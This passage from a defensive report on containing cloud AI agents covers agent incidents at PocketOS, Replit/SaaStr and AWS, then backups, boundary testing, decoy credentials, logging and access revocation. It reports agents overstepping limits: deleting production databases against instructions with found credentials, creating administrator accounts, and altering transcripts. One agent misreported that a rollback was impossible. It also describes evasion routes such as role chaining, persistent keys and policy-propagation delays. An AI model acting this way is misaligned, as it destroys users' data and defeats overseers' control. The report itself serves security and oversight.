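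When Crane asked the model why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane also published this reply, but it is weak evidence of what caused the action because the model wrote it afterwards. The safety rule quoted in the reply prohibited destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Read literally, the rule did not cover a request to delete a cloud volume.

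#### What Railway confirmed

Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms the main facts. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, the token had access to everything in the account, and Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. Railway's web dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours.

The two accounts differ about the token and the backups:

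| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower tokens | Railway did not offer them | They existed, but the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious |
| Backups | The deletion destroyed them | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster copies elsewhere |
| Recovery | PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old | Railway later recovered all the data |

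The disagreement about tokens is partly over what "narrower" means. Railway could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but Crane also wanted to limit which operations the token allowed. A token that manages production domains has to work in production, so limiting it to one environment would presumably still have let it delete the production volume.

For a time, PocketOS's customers worked from three-month-old data, and Crane helped them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data after Crane's post, and he announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The outlet had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so Cursor had not confirmed what the agent was doing before it sent the request.

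Railway had also documented that its API deleted volumes permanently, but the warning did not protect this customer or another who lost a volume on 13 April. When the other customer asked for help in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

#### Which controls would have worked

| Control | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
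|---|---|
| An instruction to avoid destructive commands | No, by Crane's account the agent had one |
| A separate staging environment | No, because the token also worked in production |
| A token that allowed only domain changes | Yes |
| A machine for the agent with no production credentials on it | Yes |
| A deployment role that the agent could not assume | No, because the agent found another credential |
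| A tool gateway | Only if the agent had no other way to reach Railway |
| Approval enforced by Railway's API | Yes, if the agent could not approve its own request |
| A 48-hour delay | No, but PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion |
| Locked backups in another account | No, but PocketOS could have restored recent data |

A careful promotion path alone would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent never proposed a change. It went directly to the provider, using a credential that let it bypass review. A company that adopts the six steps also has to search the agent's machine for credentials that would let the agent skip them. The agent could not have used PocketOS's domain token if the token had expired after the job it was made for.

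Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which gives agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. An agent that also has a shell can bypass the server with a token it finds on disk, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

### The Replit deletion and separate databases

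Replit introduced its separate databases after an earlier deletion in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's agent. According to Fortune, the agent deleted live records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes that Lemkin had declared.

The freeze was only an instruction. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters and complained that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The development version and the live app used the same database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The agent's existing credential therefore gave it access to live data.

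The agent also wrote, incorrectly, that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself. After such an incident, users should check the recovery options with the provider rather than rely on the agent that caused it.

On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases in a post that NDTV reproduces. This separation would probably have stopped the SaaStr deletion, because the agent would have had access only to development data. It would not have been enough to protect PocketOS, which already had a staging environment.

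Separation also fails when a copy still points to the original's data. When users of Replit's older system copied an app, the copy kept the original's database address, so both apps wrote to the same data. Replit shut down those shared databases in June 2026. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an agent to test repairs on copies of his files. The test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the live files. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the stored history that could have restored them.

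An agent with access to both test and production environments can also confuse them. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's production database after mistaking it for the test one. Backups recovered only part of the data. A clearer label might have prevented the mistake, but removing the agent's production credential would have protected the database even if the agent had confused the two.

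### Amazon's outage of December 2025

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December. The report, summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the newspaper, AWS treated such tools as extensions of the people running them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

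In its own account, Amazon blames user error, "not AI". An engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, and the company argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, the service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

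Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts of the December outage differ mainly on its cause. An access role was too broad, and Amazon does not deny that Kiro was involved. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the outage whatever tool the engineer was using. But a person with the same role might have hesitated before deleting a live environment to fix a fault, so a role that was tolerable for people became riskier with an agent. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which addresses the missing approval that the newspaper's sources described.

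#### Approval for every AI-assisted change

In March 2026, Amazon went further in its retail business by requiring a senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change made by junior and mid-level engineers. An internal briefing had identified a "trend of incidents" linked partly to such changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which again draws on the *Financial Times*. In *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a copy of the newspaper's article, Amazon describes the review of these outages as a normal part of business.

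This rule selects changes for approval by who wrote them and how, rather than by whether the company can undo them. It may catch bad code that automated checks miss, but it requires far more approvals. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that a smaller staff has to handle these approvals, because Amazon has reportedly laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025.

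Still, the outages show that sorting changes by reversibility alone is not enough, because customers can lose a service for 13 hours even if engineers eventually restore everything. If a reversible change affects many people, a company can first install the new version for a small share of users and have the pipeline return to the old version if errors rise. This limits the harm without relying on a senior engineer to find every fault by reading the change.

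### Recovering from a bad change

Recovery controls determine how much the company can get back after an agent deletes something, but they do not prevent the deletion. An agent with enough permissions can also disable some of these controls.

| Control | What it does | How an agent could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion protection | Refuses to delete a table or database until someone turns the setting off | Turn the setting off first, or delete the records one by one |
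| Delayed deletion | Keeps a deleted resource for a set time | Cause damage that nobody notices in time |
| Versioning | Keeps old versions of files when someone overwrites or deletes them | Delete the old versions too |
| Backup in the same account | Keeps a copy from an earlier time | Delete the backup |
| Locked backup in another account | Keeps a copy that production identities cannot delete | Stop new backups, or corrupt data before the next one |

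With deletion protection on, deleting a resource takes two requests, one to turn off the protection and one to delete the resource, which helps prevent mistakes. It does little to stop an agent that treats the refusal as another error to fix, unless the agent's role lacks permission to change the setting. Amazon S3's Object Lock strengthens versioning by preventing anyone from deleting a particular version for a set period. Someone can still add a newer version of a locked file, but the original stays intact, according to sysdesign-wiki, a site that summarises AWS's design guidance.

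#### Backups that an administrator cannot delete

AWS Backup stores copies in containers called vaults, and a company can lock a vault so that nobody can delete its backups early. The lock has two modes. According to AWS, users with sufficient permissions can remove a lock in governance mode. In compliance mode, neither the root user nor AWS can change or delete the lock after a cooling-off period, as long as the vault holds backups.

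The company sets the cooling-off period, which must be at least 72 hours, when it creates the lock. If it sets no period, any user with the right permissions can remove the lock at any time, so an administrator who left that field empty might wrongly believe that the backups were permanent.

A lock in governance mode is enough to stop a production administrator who has no access to the backup account. Compliance mode also protects against someone who takes over the backup account, but it binds the company too. If an engineer mistakenly sets a ten-year retention period and does not notice during the cooling-off period, the company has to keep the backups for ten years. Closing the backup account would destroy the backups despite the lock, so the rule that stops member accounts from closing themselves also protects backups.

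AWS also offers a vault with the compliance lock built in. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* explains that a company can share such a vault with another account and restore from there, which saves time when the original account is unusable. But AWS acknowledges that an intruder with root access to the backup account or the management account could lock the company out of its backups, even though they still exist. In June 2025, AWS (2025) added a way for several authorised people to approve access from another account. Because no single person can grant this access, an agent that had taken over one administrator's login could not grant it either.

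#### How much the invoice company could lose

The hypothetical company backs up its production payments table every 6 hours, starting at midnight, and stores the copies in a locked vault in the backup account. If an agent deletes the table at 11:59, the company restores the 6:00 backup and loses just under 6 hours of drafts. If deletions are equally likely at any time, the average loss is 3 hours.

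The 6-hour limit depends on the agent's credentials having no access to the backup account. It also assumes that every backup works and that someone notices the damage before the next one:

| What happens | Most data the company could lose |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes the table, and staff notice at once | 6 hours |
| The same, but the latest backup failed | 12 hours |
| The agent corrupts records, and staff notice 3 days later | 78 hours, if they restore the whole table |
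| The agent can also delete the backups | Everything since the last copy kept elsewhere |

In the third row, every backup made during the three days contains some corrupted records. The last clean copy could be 6 hours older than the corruption, so the company could lose 72 + 6 = 78 hours of data. Staff could reduce the loss by recovering good records from later backups, but that takes time. The company also has to keep backups for longer than errors usually go unnoticed. If it kept them for only two days, it would have no clean copy left.

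Until Railway recovered its data, PocketOS was in the position described in the last row, because its newest usable backup was from three months before the deletion. The figures for lost data also exclude the time a recovery takes. PocketOS waited about three days, while its customers had to serve people arriving to collect cars. The company should practise restoring the table in the evaluation account, using masked data, to learn how long a real recovery would take.

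### When tight separation slows repairs

An agent that works only in development will miss faults that occur only in production. Suppose the invoice agent fails on one supplier's invoices because the supplier's name contains an unusual character. The invented invoices in development do not include that character, so the coding agent's tests will not reveal the fault.

Development and production databases can also differ in structure. When a user publishes an app, Replit copies changes to tables and columns but not to triggers or functions, which are small programs stored inside the database. An app that needs a trigger or function may work in development and fail in production. An agent that cannot see production may then try to fix the failure by rewriting correct code.

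Separating environments slows work even when nothing is broken, and if it slows ordinary work too much, the people it protects may remove it. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a discussion on Replit's forum, one user accepts the reasons for separate databases but finds the separation annoying for an app that changes constantly. Another suggests pointing the live app at the development database, which would undo the protection that Replit added after the SaaStr deletion.

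#### Read-only access

An agent usually needs only read access to diagnose a fault. Replit's agent reads production data through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. The agent can find the unusual character there but can't alter the live records. Very recent changes may not have reached the replica, so it is less useful for a fault that began a few seconds ago.

A coding agent with read-only access can still leak real invoices, and hidden instructions in an invoice might influence the repair the agent proposes. Logs and settings can be riskier than the data because they sometimes contain passwords. An agent that reads the password for an account with write access is in practice no longer limited to reading. The company could start by giving the agent error messages and a copy of the failing record with names and bank details replaced. The masking would have to preserve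 the unusual character from the example above, or the agent would still miss the fault.

#### Temporary elevation

Some repairs cannot wait for the normal change process. With temporary elevation, a person grants the agent extra permissions that cover one repair and expire automatically. After its own incident, SaaStr similarly concluded that agents should get production access only with explicit, temporary authorisation and full records of what they do.

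To correct the supplier's records, the company could let the coding agent update one field in one table for 30 minutes. The grant should name the incident and the person who approved it. It should exclude deletion and changes to backups. It should also exclude changes to identities, because an agent that created a new access key during those 30 minutes could keep using it afterwards.

Like short sessions, the time limit does little to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds. Protection therefore depends mostly on narrow permissions, but during an outage people are under pressure to grant broad ones. An engineer who does not know what is wrong cannot say which field the agent will need, and may give it access to the whole database.

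A senior employee at Amazon Web Services (AWS) told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages foreseeable. If skipping a review saved 20 minutes on each repair, a company would need 39 successful repairs to make up for one 13-hour outage.

For most repairs, it seems better for the agent to diagnose the fault with read-only access and write the fix, and for the pipeline to apply it after a quick review. A reviewer would need only seconds to question a plan that begins by deleting the environment. Temporary elevation is then for cases where waiting for even a short review would do more harm than a mistake, such as when a fault is corrupting more records every minute. Even then, a person can prepare a narrow emergency action in advance, such as pausing the invoice agent, and let the coding agent trigger only that.

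## Testing the boundary, detecting breaches and revoking access

If an engineer widens the coding agent's role during an outage and forgets to narrow it afterwards, nothing breaks, so nobody has a reason to notice. The hypothetical company can find such a gap only by testing what its agents can do. It also needs a way to detect when an agent crosses the boundary and revoke its access.

### A procedure for testing

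The tester should preferably be someone who did not write the policies. For each agent, the procedure has five steps:

1. List every credential the agent can obtain.
2. Work out the effective permissions of each credential.
3. Follow the roles that the agent can assume, and work out their permissions too.
4. Attempt forbidden actions from the agent's own environment.
5. Repeat all this after every change that could affect the result.

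A search of the machine's files, settings and memory will not find every credential. On Azure, a virtual machine can have a managed identity, which Azure maintains so that programs don't need to store a password. According to Microsoft's *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions*, any code running on the machine can request tokens for that identity. An agent with a shell could therefore get a token even if the disk held no secrets.

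The tester can work out effective permissions on AWS using the formulas and automated policy analysis described earlier. Credentials for outside services, such as PocketOS's domain token, need a separate check with the provider.

An agent may be able to reach places that its own policy doesn't mention, because one role can assume another. For example, if a coding agent can assume a build role, and the build role can assume the production deployment role, the agent can reach production in two requests. The tester therefore follows each role to the roles it can assume until no new ones appear, and includes any role the agent could use by replacing the code of a program that runs with that role.

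For the production invoice agent, working on a task for supplier 1042, the attempts could include these:

| Attempt | Expected refusal | What an unexpected success means |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in another agent's datastore | Access denied | The agent's role is too broad, or the other datastore's policy admits it |
| Read supplier 2077's invoice | Access denied | The program is not limiting each session to one supplier |
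| Assume the role that approves payments | Access denied | The agent can approve its own drafts |
| Write a draft without using the tool gateway | Access denied | The gateway's limits on amounts and bank accounts are optional |
| Draft a payment to an unregistered account | Refused by the gateway | The rule is missing, or the gateway trusts the account number in the invoice |
| Create an access key | Access denied | The agent can keep its access after its session expires |
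| Use the agent's credential from outside the company's network | Access denied | A thief could use a stolen credential from anywhere |
| Send a dummy file to an outside server that the company controls | No connection | Invoices can leave without any request that IAM would check |
| Delete a test entry in the log archive | Access denied | The agent can remove evidence of what it did |

Each session should also include an action the agent is allowed to take, such as reading one of supplier 1042's invoices. If the test credential has expired, every service will refuse every request, even if the boundary is weak. The tester should also check the reason for each refusal, because a "not found" error may mean only that the script misspelled a table's name.

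The attempts must do no harm if they succeed. Testing deletion on the live payments table would be reckless, but deleting a dummy table proves little if the real one has a different policy. The company can attempt the deletion in the evaluation account, on a copy with the same policies, and use policy analysis to check the live table.

### Why one passing test is not enough

A boundary can open without anyone making an obvious mistake. Suppose an engineer lets the invoice agent read a bucket of shared settings so that it can look up currency codes. The bucket contains nothing secret, so the reviewer approves the change. Two weeks later, another engineer stores the deployment pipeline's token there, thinking that only the pipeline reads the bucket. Either change would be harmless alone, but together they let the invoice agent install code in production.

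According to OpenAI, one common cause of accidental security gaps is a combination of seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Reviewing each change separately misses these combinations, and 20 changes in a month form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), too many for a reviewer to consider. Rerunning the tests is easier because they examine the system's current state, regardless of the sequence of changes that produced it.

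Individually harmless services can combine in the same way. During the July incident, one of OpenAI's workloads used a public testing service to build a long web address that contained a whole page, including a small program. It then had a public screenshot service open that address. The program ran in that service's browser and fetched information from other sites, and the workload got the results from the screenshot. If both services had been on a list of permitted sites, someone checking the sites one by one would have thought the list was safe.

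AWS can alert a company to policy changes in near real time, and the alert could start the tests automatically. But no policy changed when the second engineer saved the token in the settings bucket, so the company also needs to run the tests on a schedule. AWS warns against reviewing agents annually just because the company reviews employees' access annually. Agents' permissions can change much faster as teams add tools and rewrite prompts.

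A test that runs too soon after an engineer tightens a policy may still find the old permissions. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* advises companies to verify that changes to roles and policies have spread through its systems before production depends on them.

### Continuous probes and decoy credentials

A probe is a program that attempts forbidden actions at regular intervals and raises an alert if one succeeds. It detects a control that has stopped working, even if no agent has exploited the failure. If a gap is equally likely to open at any time, an hourly probe finds it after 30 minutes on average, while an annual test takes six months.

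OpenAI is adding automated probes to its research environments. It also recommends that organisations continuously run their own AI agents to try to break their most important security rules. OpenAI was itself still moving towards this kind of continuous testing when it published its plan in August. An agent may find routes that the author of a fixed script didn't know about, but an agent that searches for weaknesses needs a strong boundary of its own.

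A decoy credential looks useful but grants access to nothing. The company could put one in a file called "production-admin" on the coding agent's machine and raise an alert whenever anyone tries to use it. The alert can expose an agent or intruder looking for more access, even if every control still works. In the PocketOS case, a decoy might have revealed that the agent was searching for credentials, but only if it had tried the decoy before the real token. Decoys also miss an agent that misuses its normal permissions, for example by drafting an inflated payment.

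Decoys cause false alarms when legitimate software or staff touch them. Backup software may read the decoy file, a security scanner may test every key it finds, and a new engineer may try the login. Suppose the company's agents complete 20,000 runs a month. If an agent opens the decoy file for an innocent reason in one run in 5,000, and while searching for credentials in one run in 20,000, the company can expect four false alarms and one real one each month. Alerting when the credential is used, rather than when the file is opened, should remove many of the false alarms.

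A probe may report a success because a recent policy change has not spread yet, or because an engineer has deliberately opened a route for maintenance. It also sets off the company's other alarms, because its requests look like an attack. The security team should match each of these alerts with the probe's schedule and the machine it runs on. The probe's session name is not enough to dismiss an alert, because a hijacked program that can assume the same role could use that name too.

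### Logs that an agent cannot rewrite

An alert is not much use if investigators can't tell who acted. Giving an agent its own role distinguishes it from employees, but its identity can be lost when it acts through another service. AWS's tool gateway, for example, runs under its own role, so if four agents draft payments through one gateway, the payments table's log may record the gateway's role for all of them.

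A task identifier solves this if every component passes it on. The intake program could create the identifier "invoice-run-8841" and give it to the invoice agent's program, which would include it in each call to a sub-agent or the gateway. The gateway would record the identifier alongside its own request to the table. For agents that serve employees, each task should also include a signed token that identifies the user. As with session tags, programs outside the model's control should add these values.

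How to pass on the identifier depends on how one agent calls another. If the first agent assumes the second's role directly, AWS recommends including the first agent's name in the session name, so that the chain appears in CloudTrail. If the agents exchange messages through AgentCore, each runs under a separate role session, so there is no chain of roles to follow and the identifier has to be in the message.

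The log must also be out of the agent's reach. The company should send records to the log archive account as they are made, and use a service control policy to stop agents from turning logging off. Records made by the service that receives a request are more reliable than those made on the agent's machine, because anyone who controls that machine may be able to alter its records. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though as far as the researchers could tell, the changes were always small.

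Investigators still need transcripts, because cloud logs do not contain the agent's reasoning. Comparing transcripts with logs can also reveal a problem that neither would show alone. For example, if CloudTrail contains a deletion that is missing from the agent's transcript, either the transcript is incomplete or someone else is using the agent's credential.

### Revoking access

Once an agent has crossed the boundary, responders should work in this order:

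1. Stop the agent's process and prevent new runs from starting.
2. Deny requests from its live sessions.
3. Replace every secret it could have read.
4. Remove the identities it created.
5. Inspect the other accounts and outside services it could have reached.

Responders should stop the agent's process first, because a running agent can undo the later steps. It can request a new session after responders deny the old one, or read a new password as soon as they save it. Responders should keep the machine's disk, which may contain the only record of what the agent found. OpenAI preserved the storage for this reason when it took its compromised package service offline on 5 July.

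#### Three ways to cut off an agent

Deleting a role's policy, revoking its sessions and ending the running agent have different effects:

| Action on AWS | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the role's policy | Requests that relied on that policy, even with credentials issued earlier | The agent's process, and any access that a resource's own policy grants |
| Revoke the role's sessions | Requests with credentials issued before a cut-off time | The agent's process, which can obtain new credentials |
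| End the running agent | New requests from that process | Requests from anyone who copied its credentials, until they expire |

The "Revoke active sessions" button in the AWS IAM console attaches a policy to the role that denies all requests made with the affected credentials, but the credentials continue to exist. The label can confuse people because AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that temporary credentials cannot be revoked. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the policy covers credentials issued up to about 30 seconds after someone clicks the button, so an agent that assumes the role after that is unaffected.

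A stronger option is to attach a policy that denies everything, with no cut-off time. This blocks new sessions as well as existing ones. It also overrides any access granted by a resource's own policy, which deleting the role's policy would leave in place. The invoice agent uses two roles, so responders have to attach the deny policy to both.

Denying a whole role also stops every other session that uses it. If 40 invoices are in progress, all 40 runs fail. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives ways to deny a single session by its name, or all sessions with a particular source identity. The source identity is harder to escape because it stays the same when the agent assumes another role. This statement denies every session that carries the invoice agent's source identity:

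```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {"aws:SourceIdentity": "invoice-agent"}
  }
}
```

If the denial is in a service control policy, it applies in every member account to which the policy is attached. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* describes a similar method for employees, which works even if the person uses an active session to move to other accounts and roles. The company should prepare the policy in advance so that responders only have to add a name. The denial does not cover any session that the agent started without a source identity, which is another reason for trust policies to require one.

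#### How quickly a denial takes effect

Permission changes take time to spread through a cloud provider's systems. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives separate estimates of this delay for policies and groups. For Azure, Sumarigo-MSFT (2024), a Microsoft employee answering a customer's question, gave figures for role assignments and managed identities.

| Change | Time to take effect |
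|---|---|
| AWS: edit a role's policy | Possibly a few minutes |
| Google Cloud: edit an allow or deny policy | Typically 2 minutes, but potentially 7 or more |
| Google Cloud: remove an identity from a group | Typically several minutes, but potentially hours |
| Azure: remove a role assignment | Up to 10 minutes |
| Azure: change a managed identity's group or role | Potentially several hours |

Even a two-minute delay is long when an agent can delete a database in seconds. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* points out that an identity that can edit policies could also use the delay to reverse the denial. A service control policy protects better against this because an agent in a member account cannot edit it.

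Changes to Azure's managed identities take effect slowly because Azure caches their tokens for around 24 hours and Microsoft does not support forcing a refresh. Deleting the identity prevents new tokens but leaves existing ones valid until they expire, according to Entra Diff's *Managed Identities Faq* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft also has a feature that revokes tokens immediately, but it covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to data such as email and staff directories, and excludes managed identities, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. If the invoice agent ran on Azure under a managed identity, the quickest response would therefore be to stop its machine and block its network.

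#### Secrets, new identities and other accounts

Responders should replace every secret the agent could have read, not just those it is known to have used. Deleting an old secret may not disable it at once. Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds* describes ten trials in which deleted Google API keys kept working for an average of 16 minutes, although Google's console showed them as deleted immediately. Daily Security Review's *Deleted Google API Keys Stay Active for Up to 23 Minutes* reports that service account keys stopped working in about five seconds, and that Google declined to change the delay for API keys. Responders should keep watching for use of an old key after deleting it.

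An agent may also have created identities that still work after its original credential is revoked. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had made. The security company Rapid7 warns that intruders can also edit an existing role's trust policy to admit an account they control. A search for unfamiliar names would miss this because the role is legitimate, so responders have to compare trust policies with an earlier copy.

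Responders can inspect the other accounts by searching their logs for the agent's source identity, its keys and the addresses it used. Outside organisations may hold evidence missing from those logs. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, it contacted Hugging Face and learned that the company had already replaced two of them after a break-in there. The match helped both companies realise they were probably investigating the same incident.

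Responders should practise the whole procedure. AWS's *Revoke user access* recommends automating the equivalent steps for a compromised employee, and an agent acts faster than an employee.

### Measures for a regular review

A review can use five measures. The figures in the last column are invented for the invoice agent:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unused permissions | Permissions with no recorded use in 90 days, out of all those granted | 1 of 3 |
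| Reachable datastores | Datastores that the agent could read or change in tests | 1 of 12 |
| Time to detect | From a forbidden action to the alert | 4 minutes |
| Time to stop | From the alert to the last request that a service accepted | 15 minutes |
| Traceable actions | Log entries that match a task, out of those sampled | 188 of 200 |

Time to stop should be measured to the agent's last accepted request, because access can continue after someone clicks the button to revoke it. Help Net Security, reporting on Delinea's September survey, notes that some organisations can revoke an agent's credentials at once but need longer to end its session. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could act for an hour after it first attracted attention, though this would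 still be a great improvement on July.

The average time to detect leaves out incidents that nobody detects, so a company that notices only two out of ten forbidden actions, both within a minute, would report an excellent figure. To avoid this, the security team can run drills in which a tester takes ten harmless forbidden actions without warning the people on duty, and report how many they noticed and how quickly. Untraceable entries deserve similar attention, because if 12 of 200 sampled actions match no task, an intruder may have taken some of those 12.

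Survey results suggest that many companies would do poorly on these measures. In Delinea's survey of 2,254 IT and security leaders, nearly all said their organisations had a formal policy on which data AI tools could access, but only about 51% checked access against policy in real time. Fewer than one in five had detected their latest case of out-of-scope access as it happened, and many took a day or longer.

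Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports that in another survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The article does not name a sponsor, though it quotes an executive at Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches.

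The 49% may be too high, because someone who has never tried to trace an agent's action may not know that the records are incomplete. A company can get a better figure for itself by picking 200 log entries at random and trying to find the task behind each one.
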